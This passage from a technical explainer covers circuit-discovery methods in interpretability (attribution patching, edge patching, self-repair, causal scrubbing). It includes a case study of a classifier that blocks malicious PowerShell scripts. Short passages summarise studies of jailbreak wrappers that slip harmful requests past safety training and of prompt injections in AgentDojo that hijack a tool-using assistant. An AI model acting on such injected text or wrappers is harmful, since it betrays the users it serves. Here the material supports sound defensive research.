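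The errors come mostly from how the rest of the network responds to the change. For feed-forward neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function with the curvature of the whole path to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, so examining a component in isolation does not show whether its estimate is reliable.

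Errors of this size can remove a head from the candidate list. L4H11 in GPT-2, one of the previous-token heads that the search in *Interpretability in the Wild* reached last, had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task (0.765). Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, which doesn't match its role in the original study, but the label doesn't affect the scores.

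Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. L4H11 scored 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

One suggestion is to compute the correction only for flagged components. This saves less computation than it appears to, because the correction is itself the numerator of the score. The score is more useful for deciding which heads to patch exactly.

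### Spending a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes how to choose which components to measure when a researcher can run only a few hundred exact patches. The researcher first patches a sample of components with both large and small estimates, rather than only those with the largest. The researcher then adds the median error in this sample to every unchecked estimate and uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

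This works when the errors on a prompt tend to have the same sign. On feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The sample has to be representative, since the average error rose in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead.

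However, both approaches identified the ten most important components almost perfectly. The correction mainly improves the estimates for the other components.

They also tried learning each attention head's typical error from one set of prompts and applying it to others. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual statements, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Where it helped, it would have to be applied to a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as learning the errors took. With only 293 pairs of scripts, patching the largest estimates exactly is a better use of compute.

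### From heads to connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to the connections between components:

estimated effect of a connection = (donor output of the sender − recipient output of the sender) · (gradient of the margin with respect to the receiver's input)

A receiver's input is a sum that includes the sender's output, so swapping that output on this one connection changes the input by exactly the difference in the first bracket. The two forward passes and one backward pass provide every term in the formula for all connections, with separate gradients for queries, keys and values. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit, the part of the model that performs the task.

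Zhang and Wang found that EAP took 1.6 seconds to score all 32,491 connections in GPT-2, including those with feed-forward layers, on 100 examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that exact scores require two forward passes per connection and example. Exact scoring would therefore take about 6.5 million forward passes in this case.

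EAP has the same problem with saturation as attribution patching. A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the recipient and the donor. In the saturated-attention example, averaging the gradient at the midpoints of five equal steps gives an estimate of 4.44, close to the true 4.39.

EAP-IG changes the whole input, or all the activations, together at each point, so its scores don't measure the effect of changing one connection on its own. Suppose two heads output a and b, and either signal is enough to block a script:

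margin = 4(a + b − ab) − 2

For a blocked script with a = b = 1, an exact patch that sets only a to 0 has no effect. Averaging the gradient while both signals fall from 1 to 0 gives each head an effect of −2. EAP-IG can therefore find redundant heads that individual patches miss, and its scores can differ from those of exact path patching without being wrong. Moving one head at a time would match exact patching more closely, but Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

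ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) uses real patches instead of gradients. It patches connections one at a time and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold, so later tests run on a model that has already lost some connections. If two connections are redundant, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the other still does the same job, then keeps the second because it has become essential. Which one ends up in the circuit depends only on the order of the tests. *APP* warns that automated searches can leave out components that work against the model's answer. In a classifier, those could be heads that push towards "allow" on a script that the model blocks.

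### Accuracy and stability

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers usually test whether the selected connections reproduce its output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with four tasks and several models. They replace everything outside the circuit with values from a counterfactual prompt and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − margin with everything replaced) / (full model's margin − margin with everything replaced)

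They repeat this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One summary score is the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were attribution methods and those that learn which connections to keep.

One method can beat another on one score and lose on the other. In six comparisons that Zhang and Wang ran on the benchmark, EAP-IG always had a larger area under the curve than EAP. But its distance from 1 was smaller in only three of them, and larger in the other three, which were all on Gemma-2-2B.

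On one of those tasks, EAP-IG's area under the curve was 3.29, so its partial circuits averaged more than three times the full model's margin. That can happen when a circuit includes the components that support an answer and leaves out those that oppose it. The distance from 1 is therefore the more useful score for learning how a classifier weighs evidence for and against a block. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of the six comparisons.

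A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still depend on which examples the researcher used. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 score 60/140, or 0.43. They also varied the wording of the prompts, the kind of corruption, and settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

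In one study, small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits. No method was consistently more stable than the others when several settings changed at once in GPT-2. Part of the instability comes from the selection step, because a slight change in score can move a connection across the cut-off.

The gradient approximation adds noise, but on the name task in GPT-2, even the exact effect of a connection varied considerably from one prompt to the next. Better estimates can't remove this variation, some of which may reflect real differences in how the model handles each prompt. In a script classifier, a head might matter for encoded commands but have no effect on downloads, so its average effect would depend on how many scripts of each kind the dataset contains.

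*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Stability across samples is therefore useful for choosing connections as well as for reporting how certain the choice is.

### Pruning heads first

*APP* proposes Accelerated Path Patching, which still uses exact path patching but runs it on fewer heads. The method first scores heads with FLAP, an algorithm for shrinking language models that relies on the size of a head's weights and activations. It then scores them again by how much their activations differ between the two prompts of each pair. The first score can retain necessary heads that respond similarly to both prompts. Path patching then searches all the heads that either score selects.

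This step removed 56% of the heads on average. If 44% of the heads remain, only about 19% of the pairs do, so the computation for path patching can fall by more than the share of heads removed. Across four models and five tasks, the method needed between 59.63% and 93.27% less computation than path patching on the full model.

The faster search also missed many heads. Averaged over all the models and tasks, it found about 64% of the heads that the full search selected. On the name task in GPT-2 Large, the full search selected 193 heads and the faster one selected 92, all of them among the 193. The smaller circuit recovered 68% of the model's original margin, compared with 93% for the larger one.

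The faster search can miss heads without making the circuit worse. On a task about choosing "she" or "he", also in GPT-2 Large, it kept 23 heads and recovered 80% of the margin, while the full search kept 73 heads and recovered 74%. The full search is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the faster one, and some of the heads it selects may be unnecessary.

Path patching never tests the heads that the pruning step removes, so the faster search can't recover them. On the name task in GPT-2 Large, pruning removed almost half of the heads that the full search selected. Attribution patching can also rank an important head too low, but it scores every head, so a researcher can test heads further down the ranking. As tested, the faster search also excluded feed-forward layers, so it could miss any that turn a head's signal into a decision to block.

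### Approximating widely and confirming by patching

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) combined approximate and exact methods to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. They patched whole layers, used attribution patching to estimate the effects of heads and feed-forward layers, and then patched the feed-forward layers and the top five heads exactly. The last step removes the approximation error for these components, but every step used the same 256 pairs of prompts. If quirks in those pairs helped a head rank highly, they would also inflate its measured effect in the exact test.

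This matters even more in a scan of connections than in a scan of heads. If none of the 28,672 connections had a true effect, normally distributed noise would typically put the largest measured effect about four standard deviations above zero.

For the 293 pairs of scripts, a workable order is:

1. Set aside 93 pairs for the final test. Keep variants of the same script on the same side of the split.
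2. Run EAP-IG with five points on the other 200 pairs and save the score of each connection on each pair. Resample the saved scores 100 times and favour connections that rank highly in most of the samples.
3. Patch the top 100 connections and 100 random ones from the rest exactly on 50 of the search pairs.
4. Choose up to 20 connections and a minimum effect, then patch those connections exactly on the 93 pairs from step 1.

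Each exact test takes two forward passes, so this takes about 26,000 passes in total, counting backward passes, while testing everything would take 16.8 million forward passes. Resampling the saved scores doesn't require running the model again.

The random connections in step 3 test whether the approximation is missing large effects. If three of the 100 have one, the search has probably missed hundreds of others. If none do, up to about 3% of the rejected connections, or more than 800, could still have large effects at 95% confidence. Testing 1,000 random connections and finding no large effects would lower that limit to about 0.3%, but would take 90,000 more passes.

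## What shows that a path carries the decision rather than accompanies it?

A search of this kind ends with a short list of connections whose patches moved the margin. Some of them will be part of how the classifier reaches its verdict. Others will be on the list because of the particular prompts, because the pasted value disturbed the model, or by luck. Five tests help to separate them, from weakest to strongest:

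| Test | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The path's values predict the verdict | The path has nothing to do with the verdict | The model may not use those values |
| Removing the path weakens the verdict (necessity) | The path is an unused by-product | The removal may have damaged the model in general |
| Supplying the path's values alone produces the verdict (sufficiency) | General damage, which rarely produces one specific verdict | The model may normally rely on another path |
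| Blocking the path downstream cancels an upstream change (mediation) | The change reaches the verdict by another route | The result may hold only for these prompts |
| The result holds on new inputs | The result is an accident of the prompts | Inputs unlike any in the test |

### Predicting, removing and supplying

Head c in the earlier example predicted the verdict perfectly, even though the margin multiplied its output by zero. Testing whether a component predicts the verdict is therefore better for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that jailbreak wrappers, the text that surrounds a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training, work by drawing attention away from the request. In three chat models the wrappers did draw attention away, but by nearly the same amount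 whether the model complied or refused. A shift common to both outcomes can't explain the difference between them, though it could still be a precondition for complying.

A follow-up experiment sampled 100 replies to one wrapped request and trained probes on the model's internal states at the first, third, fifth and tenth generated tokens. In a Llama and a Gemma model, the probes predicted well whether the reply would comply. But every reply came from the same prompt, so the model's states were identical until it sampled a different word, and the probes can only have picked up the effects of words the model had already written.

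Removing heads gave firmer evidence. Gautam and colleagues selected heads using one set of prompts. When they zeroed those heads, the model complied less with wrapped harmful requests from a second set. Its replies to harmless requests stayed close to normal, so the removal had not simply made it refuse everything. Scaling the heads' outputs up or down had weak and inconsistent effects.

Necessity also comes in degrees. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies GPT-2 small on a task of choosing between two names, where the model's average margin was 3.73. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a few active parts, to find features that respond to one particular name. Removing such a feature lowered the margin by about 0.7. With fifteen of them removed together, GPT-2 still ranked the right name higher on 98% of prompts, so the features contribute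 to the choice, but the model usually gets the right answer without them. The features that responded most selectively to their name also tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), so how closely a component matches a concept is a poor guide to its influence.

Yu and colleagues tested both supply and removal on prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in tool output is meant to redirect the assistant using the tools. They paired runs in which the attack succeeded with runs in which the model resisted, and swapped residual vectors between them at layer 20. Vectors from hijacked runs made the attack succeed in 65.4% of the runs that had resisted it, compared with 5.6% for a random direction, 6.1% for a random vector from the same layer and 7.5% for a patch at another position. The reverse swap lowered the attack's success in the hijacked runs to 15.2%.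 Like any patch of a whole residual vector, these swaps don't establish a path.

### When another component takes over

Removing a path may cost little because another component makes up for the loss. Take the earlier margin a + 3b − 2, where b copies a, and add a head d that outputs 2 when a is present and b is silent, and 0 otherwise:

margin = a + 3b + d − 2

On a blocked script, a = b = 1 and d = 0, so the margin is 2. If the experimenter removes b, d switches on and the margin is 1 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 1. The classifier still blocks the script, and b appears to be worth only 1 unit. If the experimenter removes b but holds d at its original value of 0, the margin falls by 3 units, b's full contribution, to −1, and the classifier allows the script.

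This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, also occurs in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is missing during factual recall, another increases its effect. It calls this surprising, because a model never meets such damage in normal use. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads:

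self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later-layer heads in several model families, on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation, whose divisor shrinks when a head's output is removed, rather than from another component taking over.

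*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from remaining heads and feed-forward layers that increased their support for the answer. Similar compensation appeared when the study kept the heads but stored their weights at lower precision.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading removal can be. On the name task, removing the three main copying heads from GPT-2 small changed the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and look for heads whose effect grows. In the example, removing d has an effect of 0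 while b is present and 2 once b is gone.

This score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. That rate fell to 40% when they removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were missing. When they removed the main heads and kept the outputs of the identified backups at their original values, the margin fell sharply, as it does in the example when d is held at 0.

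Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. In their account, the compensating component opposes the other one all the time, and removal merely ends the opposition. A second invented classifier shows why removal can't decide the matter. Here a head e always outputs −2b:

margin = 3a + 3b + e − 2

On a blocked script the margin is again 2. Removing b again lowers it to 1, and removing b while holding e at −2 again gives −1. The two classifiers come apart only if the experimenter weakens b without removing it:

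| Value of b | Margin with backup d | Margin with counterweight e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false, a choice much like block or allow. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later components and directions contributed at each step. For 68 of them, the contribution depended reliably on the neurons' value, and 52 of those opposed the neurons' effect on the verdict. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each response's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also showed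 this opposing response.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in those 68 cases. They are weaker evidence of how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues looked only at directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit. Both mechanisms may well exist, and either way, removing a head can understate its contribution.

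### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Backups also complicate claims about whole circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* set out three criteria for such claims. To apply them, the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit with averages and compares the resulting margin with the full model's average margin.

- A circuit is faithful if the two margins are close.
- It is complete if they stay close when the experimenter removes the same components from both, whichever part of the circuit those are.
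- It is minimal if every component matters in some setting. For each one, there must be a group of others such that, once that group is gone, removing the component as well clearly changes the circuit's margin.

The classifier with backup d gives these margins on a blocked script:

| Removed | Full model | Circuit of a and b | Circuit of a, b and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | −1 | 1 |
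| b and d | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The circuit of a and b is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Adding d makes it complete. Removing d alone has no effect, but removing it after b causes a loss of 2 units, so d satisfies minimality. The useless head c would fail, because removing it has no effect whichever other heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, adding the heads that Gong and colleagues' score selected cut the incompleteness of the name circuit from 0.47 to 0.24.

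Nobody can check completeness fully for a circuit of realistic size. Twenty heads have more than a million subsets, so researchers test a sample or search for the subsets with the largest gap.

### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which components matter. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what those components compute. The researcher first hypothesizes which components matter and which property of the input each one passes on. Working back from the output, the procedure replaces each important component's value with its value on a randomly chosen input that has the same property. It replaces all other values with values from arbitrary inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model's performance should hardly change.

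To test the hypothesis that head b passes on only whether a script downloads something, the procedure could replace b's value on a script that downloads and runs a file with its value on a script that downloads a file and only saves it. If the margin drops, b must be passing on more than the presence of a download.

A hypothesis can pass this test because it rules out very little. If no two scripts are equivalent under the hypothesis, the procedure replaces every value with itself and nothing changes. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the exchanged scripts have little in common beyond the stated property.

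The choice of score can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if a model is usually right and confident, feeding it unrelated inputs produces an enormous loss, and even a poor hypothesis looks nearly perfect by comparison. They suggest looking at the largest error instead of the average when rare failures matter, as in a filter against attacks.

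### Blocking the effect downstream

A mediation test asks whether an upstream change reaches the verdict through a particular later point. The experimenter makes the change, notes the effect on the margin, then repeats it while cancelling its influence at the later point. Gautam and colleagues calculate

mediated fraction = (effect of the change − effect with the later point blocked) / effect of the change

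In the margin a + 3b − 2, the first head had a total effect of −4 and a direct effect of −1, so the fraction mediated by b is (−4 + 1) / (−4) = 0.75. Holding the useless head c instead of b gives 0. A negative fraction means that blocking the later point made the effect larger.

Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B in four ways to resist users who suggest a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For each method, they averaged the change that training made to a layer's output, added it to the untrained model, and recorded how this shifted the residual vector at later layers. They then repeated the addition while subtracting the recorded shift at one of those layers. Across 32 prompts, the mediated fraction, which is the share of the effect removed by the subtraction, was close to 1 for all four methods at every middle layer they tried. They conclude that the residual stream transmits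 the effect.

The architecture nearly guarantees this result, because subtracting the whole shift restores the residual vector and everything the model computes from it, whichever heads were involved. Blocking the output of a single feed-forward layer is more informative because it leaves other routes open. When Gautam and colleagues did that, the training method that had acted on the model's output words gave different results from the three that had acted on its internal states, and at several points the mediated fractions had opposite signs.

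Their sufficiency test has the same limit. Copying one residual vector at layer 26 from a trained model into the untrained one recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions that only the trained model answered correctly. To test a path, the experimenter has to block or supply one component's input and leave the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

### Testing on new inputs

Even a path that passes all these tests may be specific to one kind of prompt. In GPT-2 small, Munigety found that copying the output of L9H9 recovered 1.02 of the margin's gap on the original prompts and 0.96 after he reworded them. The name features still responded to their names in the reworded prompts, but their effect on the answer shrank substantially. The researcher therefore has to repeat the intervention on new inputs, not just check that the component still responds to them.

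Yu and colleagues saw a similar split with prompt injections. They could still read the difference between instructions and data after removing what was specific to the source of the text, but directions that worked against injections from one source transferred poorly to others. For a script classifier, new inputs should therefore include kinds of attack that were absent from the search.

### Activations that the model never produces

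Every intervention puts the model into a state it didn't reach by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural and altered activations for three common methods and found that each moved activations outside their usual range. This can happen even when every pasted value comes from a real run. For example, pasting a head's "download found" signal into a run on a script with no download command may combine it with outputs from other heads that never normally accompany it.

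Such a mismatch is harmless if later layers ignore it. It misleads when it activates a part of the model that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns inputs to class A if the sum of three units is above zero. Call class A "block". The experimenter takes the difference between the average blocked vector and the average allowed vector, and adds it to each allowed vector:

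| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked input 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Blocked input 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either allowed input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowed input 1 after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Allowed input 2 after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both verdicts flip to "block", but the first flips through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. That first flip shows that the network can be pushed into blocking, not that it blocks real inputs through unit 3.

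In the same network, using an average as the donor can mislead. Pasting in either of the two blocked vectors produces a block, but pasting in their average wouldn't, because it gives a sum of exactly 0.

Grant and colleagues recommend moving the altered vector back into the range of natural ones and checking whether the effect survives. In the first case, it doesn't survive. They also recommend testing the same intervention in different contexts, since a change that looks harmless in one can alter the output in another. No method yet identifies every harmful case. For heads, it is sensible to take donor values from closely matched scripts and to try partial changes as well as full ones. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, found a linear relationship within the range of natural values, but larger changes had less and less additional effect.

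### Patching a chosen direction

To learn what a head passes on, researchers sometimes patch only one direction within its output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al.) describes the risk that this direction can combine a part that differs between the two runs but has no effect with a part that has an effect but is the same in both.

Let a component output two numbers, u and v. Later layers ignore u and respond strongly to v, while the real signal p travels by another route:

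margin = 8v + 4p − 2

On a blocked script, u = 1, v = 0 and p = 1, so the margin is 2. On an allowed script, all three are 0 and the margin is −2. The experimenter copies only the position along the diagonal between u and v from the blocked run into the allowed one. This changes (u, v) from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the margin becomes 8 × 0.5 − 2 = 2. The patch appears to recover the whole decision from a component that plays no part in it. Copying u alone, v alone or both together leaves the margin at −2.

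Researchers disagree about whether to call this an "illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who develop such methods, replied in 2024 that even explanations most researchers would accept can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Grant and colleagues treat the problem as another case of unnatural activations, because v changes only when someone intervenes.

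The example suggests two checks that apply whoever is right. First, the direction's effect shouldn't be much larger than the effect of the whole output it belongs to, unless other parts of that output can be shown to oppose it. Second, the part of the direction that later layers respond to should vary between natural runs.

Yu and colleagues' work on tool choice does well on the first check. At layers 18 to 22 of a Qwen model, copying the whole residual vector from one prompt in a pair to the other shifted the difference between the two tools' logits by 34 to 47. Copying only the coordinate along one direction shifted it by 29 to 39 and flipped 82% to 98% of choices, while copying everything except that coordinate flipped 4% to 7%. They had fitted the direction on separate prompts to distinguish instructions from data, rather than searching for the direction with the largest effect. The direction's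 meaning is less certain. Both prompts in each pair were instructions, one asking for the weather and one for a calculation, so the copied difference can't simply be the difference between an instruction and data.

### The best of hundreds of heads

Besides testing a scan's top head again on fresh inputs, a researcher can run interventions that should fail if the explanation is right. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, did both for models that answer questions about images. In a scan of InternVL3, one head stood out. Patching L20H2 corrected the model's answer in 13 of 50 pairs. On 50 new pairs, Zhang compared this patch with four controls:

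| Intervention | Answers flipped, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Donor's value in L20H2 | 16 |
| Donor's value in another head of the same layer, L20H3 | 0 |
| Donor's value in the same head number one layer earlier, L19H2 | 3 |
| Random noise of the same size in L20H2 | 7 |
| Zeros in L20H2 | 5 |

The repeat result of 16 makes it unlikely that the first scan was a fluke. Patching L20H3 flipped no answers, so not every head in layer 20 has this effect, although with 50 pairs the true flip rate for L20H3 could be as high as about 7%. The difference between L20H2 and this control is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

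The noise control is less favourable. Noise flipped 7 answers and the donor's value flipped 16, a borderline difference (p = 0.056). The location clearly matters, but it is uncertain how much the content of the patch does. Zhang therefore describes the head as causal but makes no stronger claim about its mechanism.

The choice of pairs adds to the doubt. The model had answered the recipient's question wrongly and the donor's correctly, and the two questions had different correct answers. On yes-or-no questions, both runs therefore gave the same answer, so the flips moved the model away from the donor's answer. That looks more like the effect of a disturbance than of a copied signal. The choice of pairs also weakens Zhang's main finding, that patching whole layers almost never changed the answer, because patching from a run with the same answer is unlikely to change it.

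### A protocol for a block decision

Suppose a search suggests that head X detects a download command and passes this on through the keys of head Y, which then raises the margin. Before testing, the researcher should write down the path, the smallest effect that would count, and which scripts to keep for the final test. Each test then needs a comparison and a result that would count against the path:

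| What to run | What to compare it with | What would refute the path |
|---|---|---|
| On blocked scripts, give Y's keys the signal that X sends on the allowed partner script. Do this once with later heads free to respond and once with them held at their original values | The same patch from X into other heads of Y's layer | The margin falls no further than with the other heads, even with later heads held |
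| On allowed scripts, give Y's keys the signal that X sends on the blocked partner script | Noise of the same size, and X's signal from another allowed script | Either comparison raises the margin as much |
| Change X's whole output while holding Y's keys at their original values, and calculate the mediated fraction | The fraction with another head's keys held instead | The fraction for Y is no higher |
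| Replace X's signal with its signal from a very different script that also contains a download command | Its signal from a script without one | Both lower the margin equally, so X passes on something other than the command |
| Repeat everything on the reserved scripts and on kinds of attack that were absent from the search | The effects on the search scripts | The effects shrink to the level of the controls |

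The fourth result would show that the description of X is wrong, but it wouldn't rule out the path. A null result in only one of the first two rows doesn't rule out the path either, because redundant or jointly required paths can cause it. If neither removing nor supplying the signal changes the margin more than the controls do, the researcher should drop the path, even if its values predict the verdict well.

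## What did the decomposition find in a model that blocks PowerShell scripts?

PowerShell is a scripting language used mainly to manage Windows computers. Administrators and attackers use many of the same commands, so a classifier can't simply block every script that downloads a file or decodes a string. Ryan Fetterman, a researcher in Cisco's security group Talos, studied how a language model tells malicious scripts from benign ones. He found that a head in layer 0 passes a signal to a few heads in layer 12, a path much like the one from head X to head Y.

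The model is Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco released in August 2025. Its Hugging Face model card lists general security work, such as summarising incident reports and prioritising vulnerabilities. Cisco says in its summary of the study that it did not train the model specifically to classify PowerShell. Splunk's *Defending at Machine Speed* describes the underlying Llama 3 design as better suited to generating text and reasoning than to classification.

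Fetterman first examined the model in a 2025 LinkedIn article, *Applied Interpretability*, which explored interpretability methods for security models. His 2026 paper cites the article for a 16% gain in precision over the baseline when the model classified PowerShell scripts for threat hunters. Precision doesn't show which components lead the model to flag a script, so the 2026 paper intervenes on the model to identify them.

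### 293 pairs of scripts

Fetterman started with 2,556 labelled scripts, about half of them malicious, and limited their length to 12,000 characters. From these he formed 380 candidate pairs, each with one malicious and one benign script that share a suspicious command and have similar lengths. He kept the 293 pairs in which the model classified both scripts correctly.

Patching between two scripts that share a command can't reveal a head that only detects that command. Any change in the margin must come from a difference elsewhere in the scripts, such as the address each one contacts.

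But the two scripts aren't edited versions of each other, so they differ in many ways. A patch copies every difference that a head carries, including any that only happen to correlate with malice in this collection, such as coding style. The tokens also don't line up, even though the scripts are similar in length. The 200th token may be part of a web address in one script and a variable name in the other. This misalignment doesn't matter at the last position, where the model outputs its decision, but Fetterman doesn't specify which positions he patched.

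The filter removed 87 candidate pairs (23%) because the model misclassified at least one script in each. The results therefore describe how the model reaches correct verdicts on scripts like these, and don't explain its false alarms or missed attacks. The remaining 293 pairs contain only 456 different scripts instead of 586, because some scripts appear in several pairs. This makes the averages less certain than they would be if no pairs shared a script.

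### The heads in layers 0 and 12

To find candidates, Fetterman looked for heads that attend to suspicious commands, web addresses and the places where a script runs code. He disabled single heads and ranges of layers. He also defined a "malicious direction", which points from the model's representation of benign scripts to its representation of malicious ones, and measured how far each head's output pushed the representation along it.

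This search led to L0H11 and five heads in layer 12. He then patched or ablated them in groups. The average margin before any intervention was 4.71:

| Heads | Intervention | Average change in margin | Margin afterwards | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H11 with L12H15, L12H5 and L12H4 | Patching | −3.61 | 1.10 | 87 of 293 |
| L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28 | Patching | −3.82 | 0.89 | 87 of 293 |
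| The same four and L12H2 | Patching | −3.81 | 0.90 | 78 of 293 |
| L12H15, L12H4 and L12H2 | Patching | −3.31 | 1.40 | 55 of 293 |
| L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28 | Ablation | −1.89 | 2.82 | Not reported |
| The same four and L12H2 | Ablation | −2.17 | 2.54 | Not reported |

Fetterman calls the group with L0H11 the minimal route and the four heads below it the stronger late-stage bundle. The totals in the third and fourth rows come from weighting his results for each type of command by the number of pairs.

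That calculation also explains an error in his paper. In the table of command types, the "Top-5" and "H2-free" columns list the same four heads but have different numbers. The H2-free column averages −3.82 with 87 flips, matching the published totals for the four-head bundle. The Top-5 column averages −3.81 with 78 flips. The Top-5 caption probably omits L12H2 by mistake, since the name implies a fifth head.

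Three or four heads out of 1,024 thus account for a large part of the margin. It is less certain that Fetterman picked the right ones. All four patched groups contain L12H15 and L12H4, and he gives no result for those two alone, so they could account for most of the effect. He also reports no comparison with random groups from layer 12. If patching random groups lowered the margin by 2, for example, the result for the chosen heads would be much less striking.

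### Why most verdicts survive

Patching the four-head bundle removes 81% of the average margin but leaves 70% of the verdicts as they were. These figures are compatible because the label depends on each script's own margin, not on the average. Ten invented scripts give almost the same totals:

| Scripts | Margin before | Change | Margin after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 6.0 | −4.4 | 1.6 | Block |
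| Three | 1.7 | −2.5 | −0.8 | Allow |
| Average of all ten | 4.71 | −3.83 | 0.88 | |

The scripts that lose the most margin here keep their verdict, because they had more to lose.

The 81% also makes the patch look more complete than it was. It measures the shift as a share of the distance from the average margin to zero, whereas the normalised effect measures it as a share of the distance to the donor's margin. The donors' margins are all below zero because the model classified every benign partner correctly. If they averaged −3, for example, the full distance would be 7.71, and a shift of 3.82 would cover about half of it. Fetterman doesn't report the donors' average margin, but the normalised effect must be smaller than 0.81.

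A patch that copied everything that differs between the two scripts would flip every label. After the patch, the model still blocked 206 of the 293 scripts, so in those 206, enough evidence for "block" must reach the output through something other than these four heads.

### Differences between commands

The pairs fall into seven families according to the command that both scripts share. The effect of patching varies a lot between them:

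| Command family | Pairs | Change, route with L0H11 | Flipped | Change, four-head bundle | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DownloadFile | 146 | −4.84 | 20% | −5.05 | 16% |
| DownloadString | 43 | −3.77 | 44% | −4.12 | 51% |
| FromBase64String | 35 | −1.19 | 37% | −1.29 | 34% |
| IEX | 25 | −3.03 | 32% | −3.48 | 44% |
| Invoke-WebRequest | 19 | −1.92 | 47% | −1.86 | 47% |
| Invoke-Expression | 18 | −1.46 | 50% | −1.66 | 56% |
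| -EncodedCommand | 7 | −1.41 | 0% | −1.27 | 0% |

DownloadFile makes up half of the pairs and about two-thirds of the total shift. Without those pairs, the bundle's average effect shrinks from −3.82 to −2.61, while the share of flipped labels rises from 30% to 44%. The overall average therefore describes DownloadFile scripts better than it describes the other families.

DownloadFile scripts lose about 5 units of margin but mostly stay blocked, so they probably start with very large margins. Invoke-Expression scripts lose less than 2 units, yet more than half of them flip under the bundle. The four heads seem to matter most for DownloadFile if the families are ranked by margin lost, but it comes second to last if they are ranked by flips. Each family's starting margin would explain the difference, but Fetterman reports only the overall average.

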